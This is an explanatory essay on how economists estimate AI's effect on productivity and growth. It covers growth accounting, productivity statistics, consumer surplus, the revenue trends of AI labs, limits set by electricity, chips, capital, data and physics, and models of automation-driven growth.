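Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. Suppose a task makes up 10 percent of costs and becomes 100 times cheaper. The theorem's formula multiplies 10 percent by a saving of 99 percent and gives a TFP gain of 9.9 percent. If the economy needs the task in fixed proportion to everything else, the true gain is 11 percent, because the other tasks, which made up 90 percent of the original costs, are no cheaper. But if users buy so much more of the cheap task that its share of spending stays at 10 percent, the gain is 58 percent.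 The formula gives 9.9 percent in both cases because it doesn't account for how easily people can substitute one thing for another.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends the theorem to include such effects, which almost triples the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s. Oil was hard to replace, so its share of spending rose as it became scarce. The same mechanism can limit gains when the tasks that improve slowly are essential. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that it reduced US TFP growth by a total of 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014.

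The formula also gives new products a value of zero. A treatment that nobody could make before AI, for example, has no share of output to multiply.

Automated research could matter more than either. If AI helps scientists find new ideas faster, TFP might keep growing faster even after everyone has adopted AI. Aghion and Bunel leave this effect out of their estimate and call it difficult to quantify. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and GNoME, which suggests new materials, but note that someone still has to test the materials in a laboratory. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy while setting aside the most important channels. It argues that greater use of computing in research could by itself double productivity growth.

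That objection is a fair criticism of the paper's scope, but it does not make the 0.07 wrong as an estimate of what the AI of 2023 could save on existing work. Forecasts of 10 percent growth depend almost entirely on effects the formula omits, so a small result from the formula is weak evidence against them.

### Looking for AI in industry data

Economists can also start with what industries produced. Growth accounting splits the growth of an industry's output into the contributions of capital, labour, energy, materials and services, and attributes the rest to TFP. Arora (2026), the director of BEA, explains the method using the example of a company that sells AI software and knows its sales and the cost of each input.

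Each input contributes to output growth by its own growth rate multiplied by its share of costs. Suppose output in legal services grows by 5 percent. Labour is 60 percent of costs and grows by 2 percent, so it contributes 1.2 percentage points. Capital is 15 percent of costs and grows by 4 percent, contributing 0.6 points. Energy, materials and services are together 25 percent of costs and grow by 6 percent, contributing 1.5 points. The inputs contribute 3.3 points in total, and the remaining 1.7 points are TFP growth.

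TFP is whatever remains, so it includes any errors in the other figures. For example, if statisticians miss an improvement in the AI that law firms buy, they count some of the AI companies' productivity gain as the law firms'.

Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, applied this accounting to 61 private industries. They used Census Bureau surveys to rank 19 broad sectors by the share of companies that used AI in 2022, and counted the top quarter as AI-intensive. Those sectors were information, real estate and rental, professional services, company management and education. They compared the change in growth after 2021 in AI-intensive industries with the change in the others, a method known as difference-in-differences. This method assumes that without AI, growth would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

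In their baseline estimate, TFP growth rose by 2.1 percentage points a year more in the AI-intensive industries, and labour productivity growth by 1.3 points more. These industries used less labour and bought fewer services, but their output was not significantly higher than expected.

The averages behind the result make it less impressive:

| Average TFP growth per year | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
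|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 0.75% | 2.01% | +1.26 points |
| Other industries | 0.47% | −0.41% | −0.88 points |
| Difference | | | 2.15 points |

About two-fifths of the effect comes from a slowdown in industries that used little AI. Anything that slowed construction or farming in those two years, such as the aftermath of the pandemic, would make AI's effect look larger.

The result also depends on the year used to rank sectors by AI use. When Highfill and Samuels used 2018, finance replaced education in the top group and the other four sectors stayed the same. The TFP effect fell by more than half, to 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.0, so it could easily be chance. Labour savings still appeared. Because changing one sector reduced the TFP effect so much, that effect is weak evidence about AI in general.

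The size of the baseline effect is also hard to believe. Only 5.2 percent of companies reported using AI in 2022, and another 24.6 percent did not know whether they used it. If companies that used AI produced a fifth of an AI-intensive industry's output, they would have had to become more than 10 percent more productive each year to raise the industry's TFP growth by 2.1 points. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so much of the AI in the surveys was older technology, such as speech recognition. The method also does not separate industries that use AI from those that make it. Highfill and Samuels call their results preliminary and list many of these problems themselves.

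### What productivity statistics show so far

US productivity growth has sped up. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, reports for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that output per hour in the business sector grew by 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026.

| Growth per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
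| TFP | 2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

TFP accounts for only 0.2 points of the 1-point acceleration since 2022. Most of the rest came from investment, which gives each worker more equipment, and from more intensive use of workers and machines. AI may have contributed to the investment part, but only through companies' purchases of servers and software, not through more efficient use of resources.

The small change in TFP puts a rough limit on AI's effect so far. If AI had already been adding Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year, TFP growth from everything else would have had to fall from 0.5 percent to almost zero. That is possible, but a smaller AI effect is more likely. Acemoglu's 0.07 points would be too small to see in these data.

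Carollo and colleagues (November 2026) conclude that AI's effect on productivity appears small and that the recent pickup "likely reflects factors that predated" the spread of generative AI, but they expect AI to have large and lasting effects later. Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, notes that productivity growth rose to about 2.2 percent a year in mid-2022, when AI investment was still small compared with the economy. The timing better matches the increase in new business formation and job changes during the pandemic. Syverson adds that AI could be contributing now even if something else started the acceleration.

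The economist Alex Imas reads the data more favourably. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he held until March 2026 that gains in individual workplaces had not yet reached the national statistics. He changed his mind after a large upward revision and now sees signs of AI in the totals. The same month, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Goldman's two findings are compatible because, by the formula above, a 30 percent gain in 1 percent of the economy's work adds only 0.3 percent in total.

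If AI were the main cause of the speedup in productivity growth, the speedup should have been largest in the sectors that use AI most. Syverson finds such a correlation, but it is too weak to rule out chance. It is more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity growth sped up even though few retailers used AI. However, Syverson warns against excluding a sector just because it doesn't fit.

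The evidence is mixed even for the information sector. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. But Li finds that information, finance and education did not add more to national productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 than before the pandemic, while professional services did. The findings may differ partly because a sector's contribution depends on its size as well as its growth.

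The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy has entered a long period of fast productivity growth, like that of the late 1990s. At the end of 2025, this probability was 57 percent based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on TFP. The 1990s data looked similar at first, with labour productivity pulling ahead of TFP from about mid-1996. Using only data up to 1997, the model could not confirm the boom already under way. An uncertain signal today is therefore compatible with either a coming boom or an investment surge that never pays off.

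### The productivity J-curve

AI might already be making companies more productive in ways that the statistics miss. To get much from a new general-purpose technology, companies have to retrain staff and redesign how they work, but the national accounts do not treat these efforts as investment. As a result, measured productivity first dips below its true level and later grows faster than true productivity. Syverson, who developed the idea with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, calls this pattern the productivity J-curve.

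Suppose a company's staff work 100 hours and produce $1,000 of advice, or $10 an hour. The next year they spend 10 of those hours reorganising the company around AI. They produce $900 of advice and $100 of reorganisation, but the accounts include only the $900, so measured productivity falls to $9 an hour. In the third year they spend all 100 hours on advice again and, thanks to the new system, produce $1,150. True productivity has risen 15 percent since the first year, from $10 to $11.50 an hour, but measured productivity has risen 28 percent in a single year, from $9 to $11.50.

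Measured TFP stays too high for longer. The new system is capital that helps produce the advice every year, but it is not counted among the company's inputs, so growth accounting attributes its whole contribution to TFP.

For earlier technologies, Syverson and his co-authors found that productivity could be understated for well over a decade, by a total of more than 10 percent. Computers may have followed the same pattern. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes 25 years of slow productivity growth before the acceleration of 1995 to 2005.

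The J-curve can make measured growth too low only while investment missing from the national accounts is rising as a share of GDP. If companies spend a steady 3 percent of GDP on reorganisation, measured GDP is always 3 percent too low, but its growth rate is correct. To lower measured growth by 1 percentage point every year, this spending would have to rise by 1 percent of GDP each year, or more than $300 billion at the current size of the US economy. After five years it would exceed $1.5 trillion a year. Reorganisation on that scale would be hard to miss in surveys of how workers spend their time.

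The J-curve hypothesis is difficult to test, because disappointing productivity figures fit both a J-curve and a technology that does not help much. Data on individual companies could distinguish the two. If the hypothesis is right, companies that adopt AI and spend heavily on reorganisation should at first look less productive than similar companies that do not, and later overtake them, while companies that buy AI without reorganising should gain little. If the companies that reorganise never pull ahead, or if adopters gain just as much without the extra spending, the J-curve is the wrong explanation.

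Share prices could offer an earlier sign, because investors may value a company's new way of working before it affects output. Financial markets respond strongly to news about AI, while data on output and jobs so far show little change, and the Federal Reserve suggests watching whether that gap closes. But high share prices could also be the result of a bubble.

The national data do not look much like the first part of a J-curve, in which measured productivity dips. Measured productivity has risen since 2022, and in Highfill and Samuels' baseline it rose most in the AI-intensive industries. Other causes could be hiding a dip, but anyone who credits AI with the acceleration and also uses the J-curve to explain why it is so small needs to show how both can be true.

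### Benefits without a price

Other benefits never enter GDP, however accurately companies keep their accounts. If someone stops paying an accountant $200 and uses a free chatbot to fill in the same tax return, GDP falls by $200. If a household keeps paying $20 a month for a chatbot that has become much more useful, even real GDP may not change, since the US consumer price index makes no hedonic adjustment for software.

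Consumer surplus covers some of what is missing. It is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay. Someone who would pay up to $60 for that $20 subscription has a surplus of $40 a month. For a free service, the surplus is its whole value to the user.

Free services have no market price, so researchers estimate their value with choice experiments. They offer each person one of several sums, say $10, $50 or $100, to give up the service for a month. They carry out a small random share of the offers so that people have a reason to answer honestly. If 30 percent of users accept $10 and 50 percent accept $50, the median user values the service at about $50 a month. With enough different offers, researchers can estimate a demand curve and use it to calculate the average and total value. Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers used this method in 2019 and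 found that the median Facebook user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and several co-authors then proposed a measure called GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits. It starts with real GDP and adds the gains from new and free goods:

GDP-B growth ≈ real GDP growth + increase in consumer surplus from new and free goods ÷ GDP

For Facebook, this added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points to yearly US growth.

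Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the approach to generative AI in a *Wall Street Journal* article in August 2025. Users wanted an average of $98 to give it up for a month. With 82 million American adults using it, that came to about $97 billion a year. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the annual value to US consumers at $172 billion by early 2026. If the two estimates are comparable, the $75 billion increase would add about 0.24 percentage points to GDP-B growth over a little more than a year.

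GDP values everything at its price and leaves out consumer surplus, so the $172 billion surplus does not mean that generative AI is worth 0.6 percent of the US economy (GDP is about $31 trillion). A household may pay $30 a month for tap water that it would give up only for thousands of dollars. Counting the surplus for AI but not for water or electricity makes AI look too large. Because the $172 billion measures surplus, it also should not be added to Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP, which values chatbots by the cost of their computing.

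The answers also stop making sense when they get large. In the 2019 experiments, the median person wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. Across 250 million American adults, that would be $4.4 trillion, more than a fifth of GDP at the time, for search engines alone. People can demand far more to give something up than they could afford to pay for it. Values for separate services also can't be added together, because someone who loses a search engine can use a chatbot, while someone who loses both has to go to a library.

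Estimates for generative AI have two further problems. A person who uses a chatbot at work may value it partly for helping them earn a salary, which GDP already counts. If the chatbot replaced a search engine, only the improvement over the search engine is a gain.

GDP-B avoids part of the objection because it adds the *change* in surplus to growth, rather than comparing a total with GDP. But it is still incomplete unless it subtracts what people lose when older products get worse or disappear. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that free AI noticeably improves people's lives, but that GDP is not missing explosive growth. Even if the $172 billion doubled in one year, GDP-B would grow only about 0.6 percentage points faster than GDP.

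## Testing how long the AI sector can keep its pace

Users' gains from AI are still small compared with GDP, but the AI sector is growing very fast. Whether it can keep up that pace is a narrower question than whether the whole economy will speed up, and has better data.

### Revenue and computing in 2026

According to You and Bye, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. It grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a pace of 7.5-fold a year in the first eight months of 2026, so growth has been superexponential. The two companies' figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic records the full price of answers sold through cloud companies while OpenAI records only its own share.

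Physical capacity has grown more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a sixfold rise in 2023. OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Newer chips do more computation per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its power capacity, at about fourfold a year.

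Revenue has grown faster than spending on computing. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 12 times those of a year before, while its spending on computing was 4.8 times as high, at $9.9 billion, according to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Its sales per dollar of computing therefore rose about 2.5-fold over the year, though they fell between the second and third quarters of 2026. If that ratio stays flat from here, Anthropic's revenue can grow only as fast as its spending on computing.

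### Telling an exponential from an S-curve

Most new products follow an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve,

growth rate = r × (1 − Y/K)

where *Y* is the current level, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the growth rate at the very beginning. While *Y* is a small part of *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks constant. The table compares sales that triple every year with sales that start out the same way but have a ceiling of $1,000 billion.

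| Year | Exponential, $ billions | S-curve, $ billions | Growth of the S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | |
| 1 | 30 | 29 | 194% |
| 2 | 90 | 83 | 183% |
| 3 | 270 | 214 | 157% |
| 4 | 810 | 450 | 110% |
| 5 | 2,430 | 711 | 58% |

After two years the levels differ by about 7 percent, less than the error in most estimates of AI revenue. Growth rates show a slowdown sooner than levels do, because on an S-curve the growth rate falls every period.

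Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Fortune (2026) gives figures for two of the earlier quarters. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is that year's $4.6 billion minus revenue from the first three quarters.

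| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue, $ billions | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q2 | 0.8 | |
| 2025 Q3 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 2025 Q4 | about 2.1 | about 50% |
| 2026 Q1 | 4.7 | about 130% |
| 2026 Q2 | 11.6 | 144% |
| 2026 Q3 | 17.0 | 47% |

A logistic curve through the three quarters of 2026 levels off at just under $20 billion a quarter, which would mean Anthropic has almost stopped growing. But at the end of 2025, the same calculation for the last three quarters of that year would have put the ceiling at around $3 billion, which Anthropic passed in the next three months. Epoch AI also noticed the earlier slowdown and suggested that Anthropic "might have already started slowing down".

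You and Bye describe such growth as a series of stacked S-curves. ChatGPT started one, and coding agents, which write and test software largely on their own, started another in late 2025. Each curve flattens, but the total keeps rising as long as new ones begin. Revenue data can show that the coding curve is flattening, but the sector's pace over the next few years depends mostly on whether AI will soon be able to take over another large category of work, which the data can't show.

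OpenAI's growth sped up over the same months. Its revenue was nearly $7 billion in the second quarter, only about $1 billion more than in the first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that it rose nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, to $10 billion. Some of Anthropic's slowdown may therefore be due to customers moving to OpenAI, which had cut its prices. The two companies' combined revenue grew by roughly 75 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Even the lower rate, sustained for a year, would increase revenue more than fourfold, about the same as in 2025.

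Quarterly totals can also hide a recent slowdown. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimates that Anthropic barely grew between July and September. Suppose monthly sales were $2.6 billion, $3.8 billion and $5.2 billion in one quarter, then $5.6 billion in every month of the next. Quarterly sales would rise 45 percent even though monthly sales stopped growing after July. The run rate supports Blodget's estimate. It was reportedly $65 billion a year at the end of July, or $5.4 billion a month, and the monthly average for the whole quarter was only about 5 percent higher. Price cuts explain little of the slowdown, since quarterly growth would have been about 52 percent without the $600 million they cost Anthropic. A shortage of chips could explain more. Anthropic was buying extra computing at well above its usual cost, and a company short of customers would have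 little reason to do that.

Formal tests help with the past. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) compares a single exponential with one whose growth rate changes once, using the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here *n* is the number of data points, *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and *L* is the probability of the data under the model. The test selects the model with the lower score, so it adds a break in the trend only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for the extra parameters. It found a break at the end of 2023, followed by steady growth of 3.2-fold a year. With about a dozen observations, though, the test can detect only large breaks, and no test of this kind can detect a ceiling that has not yet affected the data. For chip sales, Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are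 not statistically significant.

History is also little help in judging how long this pace can last. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found no company that had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly revenue within the three years OpenAI planned. Anthropic's revenue run rate then rose from $9 billion to $65 billion in seven months.

### The ceiling set by the rest of the economy

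A firmer limit comes from arithmetic. At its 2025 growth rate of 145 percent, nominal AI GDP would rise from $251 billion to the whole of today's US GDP, about $31 trillion, in

ln(31,000 / 251) / ln(2.45) ≈ 5.4 years

| Year | AI GDP at 145% growth | Share of today's US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.25 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2026 | $0.6 trillion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.5 trillion | 5% |
| 2028 | $3.7 trillion | 12% |
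| 2029 | $9.0 trillion | 29% |
| 2030 | $22 trillion | 71% |
| 2031 | $54 trillion | 175% |

Ordinary growth in the rest of the economy hardly changes when the two lines cross. If US GDP rises 5 percent a year in current dollars, they cross after 5.7 years. Frontier AI revenue would match the world economy in about six years if it tripled every year, according to a calculation that You and Bye call very naive.

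AI's value added is part of GDP, so total GDP limits how large it can get, but that limit rises as the economy grows. Between 2028 and 2029, AI GDP in the table rises by $5.3 trillion, or 17 percent of today's US GDP. That money could come out of other industries' sales and wages, in which case AI would be replacing existing output on a very large scale. Or it could pay for new output, in which case the whole economy would be growing at the rates Amodei and Aschenbrenner predict. AI can't keep growing by 145 percent a year into the 2030s while the rest of the economy carries on as before. The limit doesn't show that explosive growth is impossible, since anyone who expects explosive growth also expects total GDP to rise.

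Halving the growth rate would postpone the problem by only a few years. If AI GDP reached $615 billion in 2026 and then grew by 70 percent a year, less than half its recent rate, it would still equal today's US GDP by about 2034.

Real, quality-adjusted growth has no such ceiling, because falling prices can offset any rise in quantity, as they did for computers. Suppose Americans always spend 5 percent of GDP on AI and nominal GDP grows by 4 percent a year. If the price of an answer of a given quality falls by 94 percent a year, real AI output grows by a factor of 1.04 / 0.06, or about 17, every year, while AI's share of GDP stays at 5 percent. Real AI growth of 2,600 percent could therefore continue long after nominal growth had slowed to single digits. It would stop when algorithms stopped improving and hardware stopped getting cheaper.

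### Electricity

AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, about as much as New York state uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the US AI sector's power bill, equivalent to about 17 gigawatts, doubled in 2025. The United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. If AI's consumption doubled every year, it would pass that figure in 2030.

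Forecasts of the industry's demand for power are much lower. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that data centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. If demand were 40 gigawatts in 2026, it would have to grow about 40 percent a year to reach that level. Computing capacity would grow faster than this because chips are becoming more efficient. In 2025 physical computing in the United States grew 3.1-fold while its electricity use doubled, so each unit of electricity did about 50 percent more work. If both rates held, computing capacity would roughly double each year to 2030, which is still fast but slower than the 2025 growth in the United States.

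### Chips and memory

Chip production has kept growing in 2026. The total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Memory is the tightest part of the supply chain. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside the processor, at 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 percent in early 2024. A modern chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, so a shortage first raises prices. Memory prices have surged, and Carollo and colleagues think that the prices of goods that data centres need may rise further while demand exceeds capacity. Renting an AI chip cost about 30 percent more per hour in May 2026 than at the start of the year.

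A company that spends 70 percent more on chips that cost 30 percent more gets only 31 percent more chips. By raising prices, a shortage can therefore keep revenue and investment growing for a while after growth in the number of chips has slowed.

On the other hand, computing power is an imperfect measure of what chips can produce. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because new systems improved more in memory and in the links between chips than in computing power. It also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models. Even the low figure is about a fifth of the number of US workers, so the chips already on order leave AI output a lot of room to grow.

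### Capital

AI companies' investment in chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1 percent of world output, or 3 percent of US GDP. So far OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its computing. They had perhaps 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025. If their share is 20 percent and their computing grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as total supply. To keep growing fourfold, investment would then have to more than double every year, even with chips improving. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output. If AI investment doubled every year from 1 percent of output, it would take up all of the world's investment in less than five years.

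Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that lenders will fund the next few years of AI computing capacity, using Anthropic as a test. Investors committed nearly $50 billion of debt to a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the money depends on guarantees. Broadcom promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion if Anthropic stopped paying, and investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of that debt. They also lent $4.5 billion without the guarantee, at 8.5 percent. The lenders and Broadcom describe the deal as the first in a platform for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $760 billion, roughly 15 times what Anthropic's programme had raised.

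That is a long way to extrapolate from one borrower, and the guarantors' finances are limited too. Investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they have to fund further increases by borrowing, issuing shares or drawing on savings. The Information reports a growing mismatch and calls capital the primary bottleneck, though its panelists were executives of companies that need to raise capital.

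Anthropic's commitments, which total $895.4 billion, indicate how much growth is already under contract. According to Yicai, about $447.5 billion of this falls before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months to September 2027. The company now spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, so next year's commitments are about 1.75 times its present spending, far below the fourfold growth of recent years. They are a minimum, since Anthropic can buy more at short notice. The rest of the $447.5 billion comes to about $116 billion a year if spread evenly through 2030. With computing at 58 percent of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need sales of $200 billion a year to cover this. That is three times the present rate, and reaching it would require much slower growth than the recent trend. About $214 billion of the total commitments depends on conditions such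 as partners obtaining finance, so tighter credit could delay or shrink that portion.

Carpinelli and colleagues count short reinvestment cycles among the risks. A railway that overestimates demand still has its track 30 years later, but a cloud company that does the same must soon raise money for new chips just to maintain its capacity.

### Data

Training also needs text, and people do not write much more of it each year. Pablo Villalobos and co-authors at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. Developers already use models to generate some of their training data, and models also learn from tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is less certain how well this works in fields without a clear right answer. A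 shortage of text would slow improvement in new models, but companies could still sell more answers from the models they have.

Of these inputs, money and memory seem most likely to slow the sector first, probably before 2030. Computing power would then multiply by 1.5 or 2 each year, instead of by 2.5 or more as it does now. Epoch AI does not expect a sudden stop, because a constant yearly budget would still add to the number of chips in use for several years.

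### Heat and matter

Over a long enough time, physics limits any exponential. The physicist Tom Murphy made the best-known version of this argument in the 2011 blog post *Galactic-Scale Energy*. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvin and water boils at 373, so boiling the oceans takes

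(373 / 288)⁴ ≈ 2.8

times the heat Earth now gives off. It absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so people would have to add some 216,000 terawatts. They now use about 20, which leaves room for growth of roughly 11,000-fold. If energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, that takes about 400 years. At 10 percent it takes less than 100, and at 30 percent about 35.

Serious warming would come much earlier. Heat equal to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight would warm the surface by about 0.7 degrees, on top of the effect of greenhouse gases. Producing that much heat would take 60 times present energy use. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would reach that level in 43 years at 10 percent annual growth and in 16 years at 30 percent. If the energy needed per unit of output fell by 10 percent a year, an economy growing at 30 percent would reach it in 26 years. Growth at Amodei's rates is therefore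 physically possible for several decades, while growth at Aschenbrenner's would fairly soon require large gains in efficiency or energy use off the planet.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in the 2021 essay *This Can't Go On* that even 2 percent annual growth cannot last another 8,200 years. By then the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its current size, and because the galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. At 30 percent growth, the economy would reach that size in a little over 600 years. Karnofsky concludes that the present is an unusual period, which could end in stagnation, collapse or a burst of much faster growth.

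The usual reply is that GDP measures value, and a better medicine or program need not contain more energy or atoms than a worse one. AI is an extreme case. Between 2023 and 2025 the sector's power bill rose fivefold while its quality-adjusted output rose 744-fold. Murphy answered in a later post that if value grew forever on a fixed supply of energy, energy would become a vanishing share of the economy, and eventually one person could afford to buy all of it. Since everyone needs some energy to live, its price would rise long before that. This is a good argument against endless growth, but it doesn't establish when growth would have to stop. Value could still grow much faster than energy use for decades, and the shortages of memory, power and credit arrive well before that limit.

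## Modelling how AI could make growth accelerate

Economists use growth models to study whether growth could speed up across the whole economy. They built many of these models to explain the past century's steady growth of 2 percent a year, but the same equations can produce growth of 30 percent or more once machines can do everything workers do.

### Machines that do workers' jobs

A common starting point is the production function

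Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *A* is technology and *α* is capital's share of income, about one-third. If the number of workers stays the same, doubling capital raises output by only 26 percent, because each worker can use only so many machines.

Suppose an economy has $300 of machines and produces $100 a year. It saves 20 percent of its output, and 5 percent of its machines wear out each year. It buys $20 of new machines and loses $15 of old ones, so capital grows by 1.7 percent and output by 0.6 percent. Growth then slows, and it stops when capital reaches about $460 and output about $115, because replacing worn-out machines uses all of the economy's savings. Further growth has to come from better technology or more people.

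Now let machines do the workers' jobs as well, so that doubling the machines doubles output. The growth rate becomes

g = s × q − d

where *s* is the saving rate, *d* is the share of machines that wear out each year and *q* is yearly output per dollar of machines. With $300 of machines still producing $100, growth is 1.7 percent, but it no longer slows down. If machines get cheap enough to produce their own price in a year, growth is 15 percent. If they do it in six months, growth is 35 percent. And if machines keep improving, *q* keeps rising and growth is superexponential.

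Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review many models of this kind and conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. They also add land and other natural resources, which saving cannot increase. In that version, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can accumulate. Today those inputs are mainly workers, who receive about two-thirds of income, so technology growth of 1.33 percent gives output growth of 2 percent. If workers were replaceable and natural resources received 5 percent of income, the same technology growth would give output growth of 27 percent.

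The economy could take a very long time to get there, however. If machines still produced only a third of their price each year, growth would start at about 3 percent and take more than a century to reach 15 percent. If they earned back their price in a year, growth would start at about 16 percent. How much growth accelerates within a lifetime therefore depends on how cheap the machines are. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of AI chips pays for itself in roughly a year, which looks encouraging, but a shortage of chips has kept rents high, and the chips cannot yet replace workers in general.

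Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put a price on a digital worker. They assume that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain, which by one estimate performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and calculate that the computing for one worker costs $15,000. In their model, society divides its investment between digital workers and ordinary capital, and growth exceeds 30 percent if

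cost per digital worker < s^(10/7) × $150,000

The same model gives the following growth rates when people save 20 percent of output, before wear and tear.

| Cost of one digital worker | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $50,000 | 13% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $5,000 | 65% |
| $1,500 | 150% |

The $15,000 looks too low as a purchase price. Erdil and Besiroglu assume a $30,000 chip that uses another $30,000 of electricity over three years. Running 40 percent of the time, it would do the work of 1.6 brains, so one digital worker would cost $37,500 for three years, and $15,000 is closer to the price of a single year. At $37,500, growth would be about 16 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu also note that with depreciation of 30 percent a year, people would have to save 40 percent of output to reach 30 percent growth. But they expect the price of computing to halve every two and a half years,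 which would make up for the higher cost in three or four years. The brain estimate is a bigger uncertainty, since a figure ten times as high would move the economy to the top row of the table. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

Robots could be worth building even if they were expensive. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, building a robot that can do any job becomes worthwhile once capital per worker exceeds half the robot's price (if *α* is one-third). The United States has about $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or $424,000 per worker, so such a robot would already be worth building at about $850,000 if it lasted as long as other capital. Growth would be slow at that price. But capital per worker tends to rise over time, so full automation would eventually be worthwhile even if robots never got cheaper, provided someone knew how to build them.

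### Ideas that get harder to find

So far technology has improved at a fixed rate. In models of research, its growth rate depends on how much research people do and how hard new ideas are to find:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

Here *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder each further 1 percent improvement in technology becomes as technology advances.

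What happens next depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty. Suppose technology takes 20 years to double the first time, and after each doubling the next improvement takes twice as much effort.

| Research effort after each doubling | Time for successive doublings | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 20, 40, 80 years | Slowing |
| Doubles | 20, 20, 20 years | Exponential |
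| Quadruples | 20, 10, 5 years | Superexponential |

For the US economy, Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated in 2020 that *λ*/*β* is about one-third. Research effort therefore has to grow about 3 percent a year to keep technology growing at 1 percent.

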